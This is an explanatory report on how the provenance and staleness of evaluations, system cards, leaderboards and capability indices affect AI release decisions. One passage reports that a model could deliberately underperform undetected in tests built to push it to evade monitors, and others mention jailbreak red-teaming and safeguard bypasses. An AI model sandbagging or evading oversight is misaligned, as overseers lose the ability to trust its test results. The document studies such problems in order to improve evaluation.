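# Provenance and Staleness of the Evidence Behind AI Safety Decisions

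## What evidence stands behind a decision to release an AI model?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and, when given the right tools, to carry out tasks such as writing software. After a developer trains a new model, someone must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which protections. The people who decide rely on test scores, reports from specialists who tried to make the model misbehave, and studies of people who worked with it. They mostly read this evidence in tables and summaries, some of which describe an earlier version of the model or a test that has since changed.

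The provenance of a result is the record of who ran which test, on which version of which system, with what settings and when. "The model scored 58% on a virology test" has poor provenance if nobody can say which version was tested. Evidence is stale when it no longer supports the claim based on it because the model, the test or the world has changed. Suppose testers found in March that a chatbot could not write working attack code. If the developer replaced the underlying model in June, that finding is stale as a claim about the chatbot, though it is still true of the old model.

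### The decision and the people who make it

Developers usually have more options than releasing a model or withholding it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the protocols for such decisions as determining whether, how and under what conditions to release a system. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with safeguards against risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, went only to users the company had vetted. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also planned to give a group of testers first access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model.

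A company also has to decide whether to use a model internally, since staff often work with it before anyone outside does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend, that was required before any internal use.

Inside companies, senior managers make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Amazon's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leaders review a report on safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision".

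Governments can also control deployment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists approval, licensing and filing requirements among the ways they can do so, along with arrangements for suspending or withdrawing a system. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer, and the government's letter gave no specifics. Anthropic believed the concern was a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the limits on 30 June after a Commerce Department review. For those eighteen days, the public had almost no information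 about where the most consequential evidence about the models came from. Legal requirements in California and the European Union also affect release decisions, and OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit them.

### The kinds of evidence

Most of what outsiders know about a new model comes from its system card, the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and contains nearly every kind of evidence in use.

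Capability tests measure what a model can do. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so different models can be compared. One benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of virology questions that include images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, while human experts averaged 0.221.

A score like that also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test however much it knows. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This is sensible, but it means that some of the scores describe a version ordinary customers never use. Two pages before explaining this, the card states that all the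 evaluations "in this section" used the final version, which a hurried reader could take to include the biology tests.

Tests of whether safeguards hold should be run on the served system, which is the model together with the instructions, filters, tools and routing in place when people use it. The served system can differ greatly from the model alone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, questions on some topics went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a capability score for Fable 5 was weak evidence of the quality of the answers users got on those topics.

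In red-teaming, people attack the system on purpose. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, and none found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Red-teamers may also rate how much a model would help a wrongdoer. For Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts judged the help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated it 0 out of 4. Averaging those ratings would hide a disagreement that a decision-maker should probably see.

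Human studies measure what people achieve with the model. In one exercise from the same Anthropic card, five biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. With only five teams, one unusually good biologist could have changed the result.

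After release, OpenAI monitors Astra by running automated checks for misaligned behaviour on all use that involves tools. This is the only evidence here that comes from ordinary use of the served system, but it arrives too late to inform the original release decision.

The record of a test as run, with its outputs and settings, is primary evidence. Anything derived from that record is secondary evidence, including the tables in a system card. A leaderboard, which is a published ranking of models by benchmark score, is one step further from the record, as is an index, which combines scores from several benchmarks into a single number. If the index is an average, a model that scores 90, 60 and 30 on three tests gets the same number as one that scores 60 on each. Developers also rely on secondary evidence. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house but generally took the figures for rival models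 from those rivals' publications or from public leaderboards. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats a system card as authoritative about the procedure a developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

One way to reach a judgement from all this evidence is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is similarly organized as a chain of numbered claims. One of the supporting claims appeals to experience with the company's earlier models, so the argument includes old evidence by design.

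It is often unclear how much any single result counts toward a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached the higher of the company's two danger levels for biology, but complained that such decisions are "a function of vibes" and asked what score would have changed the answer. If no one has said which result would change a decision, no one can tell how much a wrong or outdated result affects it.

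### From test run to policy memo

An invented case shows how a result changes as people pass it on. Tern Labs wants to know whether its new model, Tern 4, can break into computer systems. On 3 March an engineer gives the model 120 small programs, each with a deliberate security flaw, and one attempt at each. The model has a command line but no debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. It exploits 18 of the flaws, or 15%. In 22 of the other attempts, the test machine runs out of memory, and the scoring script counts each crash as a failure.

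The log contains the model's commands, the settings, the date, the exact version and the crash messages. The day before, the engineer had also tried two other wordings of the instructions and got lower scores. She kept no record of those attempts, so nobody can later judge how hard she tried to bring out the model's ability.

The result then appears in the system card as "exploit tasks: 15%" in one row of a table, with a note that the model had a single attempt. The card doesn't mention the crashes (of the 98 runs that finished, 18% succeeded) or the missing debugger. On 20 March, Tern Labs releases a later version of the model than the one the engineer tested, under the same name.

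A volunteer copies the 15% into a leaderboard but leaves out the note, which does not fit in the column. Tern 4 is ranked below models whose developers allowed ten attempts, and readers cannot see that the company ran the test itself. An analytics firm then averages the score with nine others into an index, where Tern 4 gets 61 out of 100. Nobody can work out the 15% from the 61, and a higher mathematics score would have raised the index just as a higher hacking score would.

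In November a policy analyst asks a language model to summarise the public evidence on Tern 4 and cyberattacks. It retrieves the card, the leaderboard and an article about the index, and writes that "Several independent sources indicate limited offensive capability." All three sources rely on one test, which the developer ran. In a memo to a minister, the analyst shortens the sentence to "Tern 4 cannot carry out cyberattacks". By then Tern Labs has updated the model twice and given its users a debugger.

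Nobody in this example lied, and most of the shortening was reasonable at the time. The lost details are roughly those Ulurmak and Kurban tried to preserve in their survey. They recorded benchmark results with the dataset version and test conditions where available, and attack results with the target model, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the judge that scored them. Where such details were missing, they kept only a narrower claim. Under that rule, the memo could have stated that an early version of Tern 4 exploited 18 of 120 flaws in March, with one attempt per task and no debugger.

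The version of the test matters as much as the version of the model. Anthropic recently updated its implementation of the virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new version. Their order flipped although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, which seems right for gaps this small. But a leaderboard that compared Opus 5's old score with Mythos 5.1's new score of 0.58 would rank Opus 5 higher, even though it ranks lower when both are scored on the new version.

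Claims can also be broader than the evidence supports even when the numbers are correct. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. It concluded that a high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but largely fails to support the claim of general graduate-level reasoning that some developers have drawn from it.

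### Reassuring and alarming results

Showing that a model can do something takes a different kind of proof from showing that it cannot. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's success at a task establishes a lower bound on its capabilities, but a failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because better tools, prompts or training might have produced a success.

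In a 2024 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The claim "GPT-4 Turbo can rarely exploit these flaws" would have become outdated without any change to the model. Reassuring evidence therefore understates the danger as it goes stale, and it can go stale while the developer does nothing.

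As alarming evidence ages, it tends to overstate the current danger, whereas old reassuring evidence tends to understate it. If a model broke into a test system and the test was sound, later discoveries about tools won't change that result, but it may no longer reflect the present danger. The developer may have added a filter or replaced the model, or the owners of the vulnerable software may have repaired it. Other models may also have caught up, so that restricting this one prevents little. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it replied that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without any bypass.

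Barnett and Thiergart allow that a failed attempt to draw out dangerous abilities could in principle be evidence against misuse, if the evaluators are better at drawing them out than any attacker. A helpful-only version of the model gives evaluators an advantage of this kind, as long as nobody steals it. But Barnett and Thiergart doubted that the evaluations of 2024 met the condition. Limited time also makes it harder to meet, since evaluators have weeks before a release and attackers have the whole life of the product.

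A reassuring result can also be wrong on the day of the test if the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected in tests designed to push it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, but the finding still weakens any claim that a model cannot do something if that claim rests on a low score alone.

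### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Like doctors, people who make decisions about AI models face many studies of uneven quality, and the stakes are high if they misread them. Medicine has spent decades developing ways to grade evidence, update reviews and follow up studies that journals withdraw. Organisations such as Cochrane, founded in 1993, produce systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine all the research on a question by a stated method. A drug's molecule stays the same, so a twenty-year-old trial of aspirin still applies to the aspirin sold today, but AI models can be replaced within months. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or exceeded Fable 5.1 on many evaluations, and on 9 November the company replaced Fable 5.1 with a successor, presented in *Introducing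 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A review that took a year, as one might in medicine, would span several generations of such models. AI does have the advantage that an automated test can often be rerun in hours or days, whereas a drug trial takes years, provided somebody has kept the test and its settings.

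## Can a reported result be traced to the test and the system behind it?

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B model had two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores differed because the testers had used different harnesses, the programs that put questions to a model and mark its answers. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that a score should come with a record of how it was produced. To check a score, a reader has to find the test behind it and then find out whether the system tested is the one people use today.

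### From the score to the test

Every Eval Ever is a common format for such records, together with a public database that held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. Each record describes one test run of one model. These are its main fields:

| Field | What goes in it | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | Which edition of the format the record follows | Yes |
| Run identifier | A unique name for this run | Yes |
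| Test date | When the test ran | No |
| Record date | When somebody created the record | Yes |
| Source | Who published the result, whether it comes from a document or from a run of the test, and whether the tester was the developer or an outsider | Yes |
| Harness | The testing program and its version | Yes |
| Model | Name and developer, and if known the online service or local software that ran it | Yes |
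| Results | For each score: the benchmark, where its questions came from, the scoring rule, the score, and optionally the settings | Yes |
| Link to details | A pointer to a file with every question and answer | No |

The scoring rule needs its own entry because a number alone doesn't show whether a result is good. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a test of programming. Even a named measure can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and testers may average it over words or over tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for the same model on the same text.

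The format requires the date a record was made, but not the date of the test. A score from 2023 that a volunteer copied into the database in 2026 may carry only the 2026 date. The choice is understandable, since many published scores have no test date and requiring one would have excluded them, but the test date is more useful for judging whether a result is stale.

Contributors also leave most of the optional fields empty. On average across the database's 31 reporting formats, 100% of records include the model's name and 96% include a link to the source, but only 23% include the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. More than 98% of individual entries do not identify the online service that ran the model.

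Researchers can use the file of questions and answers to settle disputes that the summary fields leave open. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen benchmarks on three models and compared their scores with the official ones, question by question. In a benchmark about matching product listings, all 1,000 question numbers matched those in the official run, but each number referred to a different question. A different version of a data-handling library had put the rows in another order, so the same procedure with the same random seed picked different products. The researchers could detect the mismatch because the format stores a hash of each question, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes.

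A record in a standard format can show a problem that only the primary evidence explains. In another benchmark, the official record showed empty answers and scores of zero for a model that gave real answers when rerun. The model's answers in the official run had all begun with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. The team could see the blanks in the shared record but had to go back to the harness's own files to find the cause.

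*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses this database to show readers what a score is based on. It places each result on a path with five levels: the family (a group of related benchmarks), the composite (a named collection that presents several benchmarks together), the single benchmark, the split (a part of the benchmark, such as its algebra questions) and the metric (the scoring rule).

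Their worked example is the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". It resolves to accuracy on the advanced mathematics split of MATH-500, a benchmark in the MATH family, within the composite published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The score therefore covers part of one version of MATH, as reported by one firm, rather than mathematics in general.

The path has no level for GPT-5's version or settings, which are elsewhere in the record if anyone supplied them. The version and settings may matter as much as the choice of test. The same paper's profile of GPT-5 includes MATH-500 scores reported by three organisations, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest, from Artificial Analysis, is half a percentage point below the figure in the worked example.

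Reuel and colleagues also compute four signals from the records:

- Reproducibility. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the software checks for the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. In agentic tests, where a model works through many steps with tools, it also looks for the plan of the run and the limits placed on it. One missing entry is enough for a warning.
- Completeness. This is the share of 28 fields that somebody has filled in for a benchmark, including its goals, scoring rules and known limitations. A partly completed field earns part of a point.
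- Provenance. The software shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and adds labels for the risks associated with the benchmark.
- Comparability. Where at least two reports exist, the software raises a warning if their scores differ by more than 5%, and lists the settings that differ.

These checks are modest. A result can pass the reproducibility check without any record of the hardware or the random seed. The comparability threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose two laboratories each draw 200 questions at random from a large pool and give them to a model that gets 80% of the pool right. Chance alone will make their scores differ by more than five percentage points about one time in five.

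### How much of the public record can be traced?

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied the four signals to about 102,000 public results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic reproducibility fields. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

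The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its descriptive fields filled in. This probably reflects the limited coverage of the automatically generated collection that supplies many of these fields more than the quality of the benchmarks' own papers. The collection had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness, compared with 11% for those without one.

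Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party. This matters more than a missing temperature setting, because a reader with a single report has nothing to compare it with. Multiple reports are more common for some well-known benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, two or more organisations had reported results for 41.4% of the models.

Scores from different organisations often disagreed. The software could compare scores from more than one organisation on the same metric in 181 groups, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. The share was 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party, but many of those pairs presumably had no scores on a shared metric. The 51.9% figure can't be generalised to all AI scores, because the 181 groups are a tiny part of the corpus and people may be more likely to repeat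 a result that looks odd.

Some of the disagreements may also come from mistaken matching. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software assigned 77.4% correctly, so it sometimes treats two different tests as one. One of the largest gaps on MMLU-Pro is for Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

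These figures cannot show what laboratories keep in private. A developer may have a full log of a test whose public entry is a single number, or the settings may be in a system card that nobody has copied into the database. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, explains in its guide *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* that a blank means "not reported" and that the database does not replace an audit. The figures support the claim that outsiders can rarely trace a published score. Somebody would have to inspect the company's files to learn whether the company itself could trace it.

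### From the test to the system people use

Even a perfect record describes only the system that was tested, and customers may be using a different one. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined the public documents of seven developers and six companies that host models. It looked for a chain of custody, a documented link from the tested system to the one in use. A provider had to name the exact version it tested, show users which version was answering them, and explain which changes would lead to a new test or narrow its earlier claims. None of the 13 providers did all three.

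The study also probed live systems in four ways. It examined answers that steer a risky request towards something safer without refusing it, which a test that counts only refusals would misclassify. It also compared access points for the model DeepSeek V3, compared languages within one system, and repeated fixed probes over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four cases. The probes were small illustrations, so they cannot show how common such variation is. The researchers also could not tell whether a difference came from the model, a filter or the hosting arrangements, because no public document linked the systems to a tested version.

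In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent update" for a change made without public notice that materially affects how a system behaves for its users. A developer can make such a change by retraining the model, rewriting its hidden instructions, adjusting a filter or sending requests to a different model. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o agree with users so readily that the company withdrew the update within four days. The model kept the same general name, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

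Many model names are aliases, which the developer redirects to whichever version it currently recommends. The alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine developers whose services Abraham and Bucknall scored also offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently pointed to.

The safety documents have the same gap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not connect either name to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a dated version that customers could request. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, so a lack of testing was rarely the problem. Anthropic came closest to a full link by naming a fixed version it had tested, but outsiders could not confirm that this version was the one answering them. One person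 did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual scores may contain errors, although they searched specifically for counterexamples whenever no provider met a criterion.

Even a dated model name may not fully identify the system that was tested. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 responses. Each response came with a code that OpenAI described as identifying the configuration that produced it. The dated version with the fewest codes, from May 2024, still returned 37, and another dated version returned 163. OpenAI has never fully documented what the code covers, and a new code may mean only that another machine answered. The results show that the reported configuration kept changing under a fixed name, but not that the answers became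 better, worse or more dangerous.

A result may also come from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Developers test checkpoints to get warnings before training ends, and by release the tested copy may be weeks old. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final version but reported some dangerous-capability scores as the highest across several internal copies, including copies without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it means that if another team later retests the released model and gets a lower score, the difference is not necessarily an improvement.

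A record also has to show whether testers examined the model before or after the developer added safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so as a substitute they used chemistry questions mild enough to pass the filters. Both models answered 70–75% of these correctly, but when the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

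Current system cards still mix evidence about a model's abilities with evidence about its safeguards. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released, but it designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block many risky cyber requests.

Routing can put a different model behind the same name. Claude Fable 5 launched with Opus 4.8 as its substitute for blocked requests, but according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, blocked biology requests later went to Opus 5. Someone who sent "Fable 5" the same blocked biology question before and after that change could have been grading Opus 4.8 and then Opus 5, not Fable 5. Some requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also go to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

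The route a request takes also depends on how the tester gets access. Developers reach Fable 5 through an API, an interface for programs. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a blocked request returns a response marked as a refusal, but with the status code that normally means success. Developers can arrange for Opus 4.8 to answer instead. A testing program that looked only for error codes could count a refusal by Fable 5's filter as a wrong answer, and the score would understate what the model knows.

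Hidden safeguards make such mistakes hard to catch. In June Anthropic apologised and made hidden restrictions on Fable 5 visible to users. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) points out that testers can mistake a hidden restriction for ordinary model behaviour, whereas visible routing lets them tell whether the model is unable to do something or the company doesn't allow it.

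### What a minimal record would contain

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that change after release, recommends logging which checkpoint, add-on components, instructions and safety filter were active when a problem occurred. Otherwise a fault in one part can look like a limitation of the whole model. The same advice applies to safety tests. The record below is for the invented test of Tern 4, and the engineer could have written almost all of it on the day of the test.

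| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can Tern 4 exploit deliberate security flaws in small programs? |
| Tester | Tern Labs' own staff; no outside tester |
| Date | Test and record both 3 March |
| Model | Checkpoint tern-4-0301, with a hash of the model file |
| Safeguards | Trained to refuse harmful requests; cyber filter switched off |
| Instructions and routing | Instruction file 12, with its hash; no substitute model, so this checkpoint gave every answer |
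| Tools | Command line; no debugger |
| Tasks | Version 1.2 of the set, 120 programs, with a hash of the files |
| Elicitation | One attempt per task; two other wordings tried on 2 March, both with lower scores |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; at most 50,000 tokens and 30 minutes per task |
| Scoring | Script version 3, which counts a crash as a failure |
| Result | 18 of 120 exploited; 22 runs crashed for lack of memory |
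| Full log | Kept by the security team, with a hash; outside reviewers may read it on request |
| Released version | Added 20 March: tern-4-0318, not tested |

Developers have the most reason to leave out the last line, but it would have done the most to stop the memo to the minister, in which "Tern 4" meant a model that nobody had tested. Every Eval Ever has named fields for many of these items, but the state of the safeguards and the comparison with the released version would probably have to go in its free-form notes, where software cannot easily check for them.

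A poor test can have a complete record. Tern Labs could fill in every line of the record for a set of 120 trivial programs. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present thorough documentation as if it were evidence of a rigorous test.

### Cost, secrecy and hazardous detail

Recording all this should add little work for developers running automated tests, even in the busy weeks before a release, because the harness already has the settings and can write most of the record itself. Batzner and colleagues supply programs that convert the logs of three widely used harnesses into their format.

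Repeating a test because nobody kept the record can cost more, depending heavily on the kind of test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning about 230,000 simple evaluations would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, and they consider the lower figure unrealistic. At the higher price, one evaluation of 1,000 short questions costs $1.60. Agentic tests are more expensive. Runs of CORE-Bench Hard, in which a model tries to reproduce published research, cost between $68 and $412. Thousands of hours of human red-teaming would be expensive to repeat, so a record made at the time is most valuable for that kind of test.

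The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A company may not want rivals to see its hidden instructions, and a full description of a filter could help attackers get round it. A developer can partly meet this objection by publishing a hash of its instruction file. Outsiders learn nothing useful about the contents from the hash, but an inspector who later receives the file can confirm that it is the same one. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall take as proof that the method is feasible.

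Developers can also digitally sign the log when a test ends, which makes any later alteration detectable. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger version in which the model runs inside a protected area of a computer chip. The hardware signs each answer together with a code for the exact configuration, so a customer could check that the answer came from the tested system without seeing how that system works. Providers would need suitable hardware and a way to manage the signing keys at a scale that doesn't yet exist for AI. The method also fails if the provider controls the whole signing process.

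A signature proves that nobody has changed a log, but not that the log is complete. If the Tern Labs engineer had signed only the run of 3 March, her attempts from the day before would still be missing. Signing every configuration could also produce more warnings than anyone could use. If one dated model name can return 37 configuration codes in two months, a rule requiring new safety tests after each change would be unworkable, so someone has to decide which changes matter.

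Outsiders can check a system without the provider's help by sending it a fixed set of questions and watching for changes in the answers. This gives a probability rather than proof, and a provider that recognised the questions could train the system to keep answering them the same way. Contracts may also prevent such testing. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restricted outside benchmarking or had terms against competing products that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test systems in good faith and in the public interest.

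Some details should not be published because they are dangerous. The transcript of a successful biology test might contain the instructions that the safeguards exist to withhold, and a prompt that defeats a filter will work for others until the developer fixes the filter. Bowen and colleagues recommend that government AI security institutes examine models without safeguards under strict security. The institutes could also read the full logs, though everyone else would have to trust their account. The developer could still publish the model version, the test date, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards, since none of these would help anyone make a weapon.

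## What do combined scores and old leaderboards hide?

Most decision-makers look at an index or a leaderboard rather than reading test results one at a time. This saves time, but it leaves out information a safety decision may depend on, such as the one test on which a model did unusually well, or the number of versions its developer tried before publishing a score.

### How an index is built

Anyone who builds an index has to choose the tests, put their scores on a common scale, weight them, and decide how to handle models with missing scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the firm does this for its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

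| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks across business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific command-line tasks (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
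| General | AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy (10%) and avoidance of invented answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, hard questions on reasoning and knowledge (10%) |

None of the nine assesses whether a model could help someone build a weapon or how well its safeguards hold up, though command-line skill is somewhat relevant to hacking.

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. To fit it into the index, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and 1,500 becomes 0.5. Because the test has a weight of 15%, that 500-point gap adds only 3.75 points to the index, although on the usual Elo scale the higher-rated model would win about 95% of comparisons between the two. If the firm had divided by 1,000, the same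 gap would have added 7.5 points. The scaling rule therefore works like a second weight, but it doesn't appear in the column of weights.

Missing scores are harder to see. *AA Intelligence Index* describes how Raschka copies the firm's totals into a public gallery of model designs. In his snapshot of 2 November 2026, only 15 of the 110 models had a total under version 5.0, which had come out the month before. Where the firm's page showed an estimate because a test was still pending, he recorded the estimate, so someone who copies the number from the gallery may never learn that part of it was estimated. The firm also freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, but the rating on the model's own page can keep changing, so the parts a reader sees may not add up to the total.

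The tests change too. Artificial Analysis published nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. The highest score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows...* The models had not got worse. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade the answers and updated one test, and scores rose slightly. Index scores from different versions therefore can't be compared directly.

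The research group Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, draws on 41 benchmarks, by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*, and most models have taken only some of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it copes. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

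1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well if they are close to its difficulty, and hardly at all if they are all far above or all far below it.

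Epoch estimates every model's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and every benchmark's difficulty together, using whatever scores exist. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Each ECI comes with a 90% interval, which describes the model's position relative to those two models. New results for other models can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and so change a model's ECI even if nobody has retested it. The method also doesn't account for why a score is missing, so if a developer publishes only the tests on which its model did well, the estimate will probably be too high.

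The larger problem for safety is that the formula reduces capability to a single number. If a model does much better on one benchmark than its other scores predict, the formula treats the difference as noise. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the data with four skills instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models. Four numbers preserve more information about a model's abilities, but they still hide any ability that matches none of the four skills.

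### Why an index is not a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis also combines several results into one number, but those results all estimate the same quantity. Suppose three trials measure how far a drug lowers blood pressure and find drops of 10, 8 and 9 units, with standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) of 1, 2 and 2. The analyst weights each result by one divided by its squared standard error, which gives weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.25 and a combined estimate of 9.5. The weights depend only on precision, so the first trial counts four times as much as each of the others regardless of how important anyone thinks it is.

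The analyst then checks whether the trials agree. A common measure, Cochran's Q, is the sum of each result's squared distance from the combined estimate, multiplied by that result's weight. If only chance separated three trials, Q would be around 2, and here it is 0.9. If the third trial had found a drop of 1 instead of 9, Q would have been about 16, and the analyst would have needed to look for a reason, perhaps a different dose, before trusting any average.

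An index has no equivalent of this check. A model that scores 80 in programming and 20 in physics may simply be better at programming, so the gap is no reason to suspect a problem. Artificial Analysis chose its weights to reflect which kinds of work matter, and has changed them to emphasise tasks that use tools. Epoch's method is closer to a meta-analysis, because it estimates how noisy each benchmark is and relies less on the noisy ones. But it still defines "general capability" as whatever the benchmarks have in common, so a different set of benchmarks would define it differently. The conflicting MATH-500 scores for GPT-5 would suit a meta-analysis better, though someone would first have to explain why they differ so much.

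### What an average can hide

Suppose two models take tests of general knowledge, programming and planning a cyberattack. Model A scores 90, 90 and 30, and Model B scores 60, 60 and 90, so both average 70. If a company requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 on the cyberattack test, only Model B needs them, but nobody can tell that from the averages. A more dangerous model can also get a higher average. If Model B's cyberattack score rose to 99, its average would rise to 73.

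Changing the weights only changes which models get the same total. If the cyberattack test counts double, Model A gets 60 and Model B gets 75, but a model that scores 60 on that test and 90 on the other two also gets 75 and doesn't need the safeguards. Real models' scores can be just as uneven. In Raschka's snapshot, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

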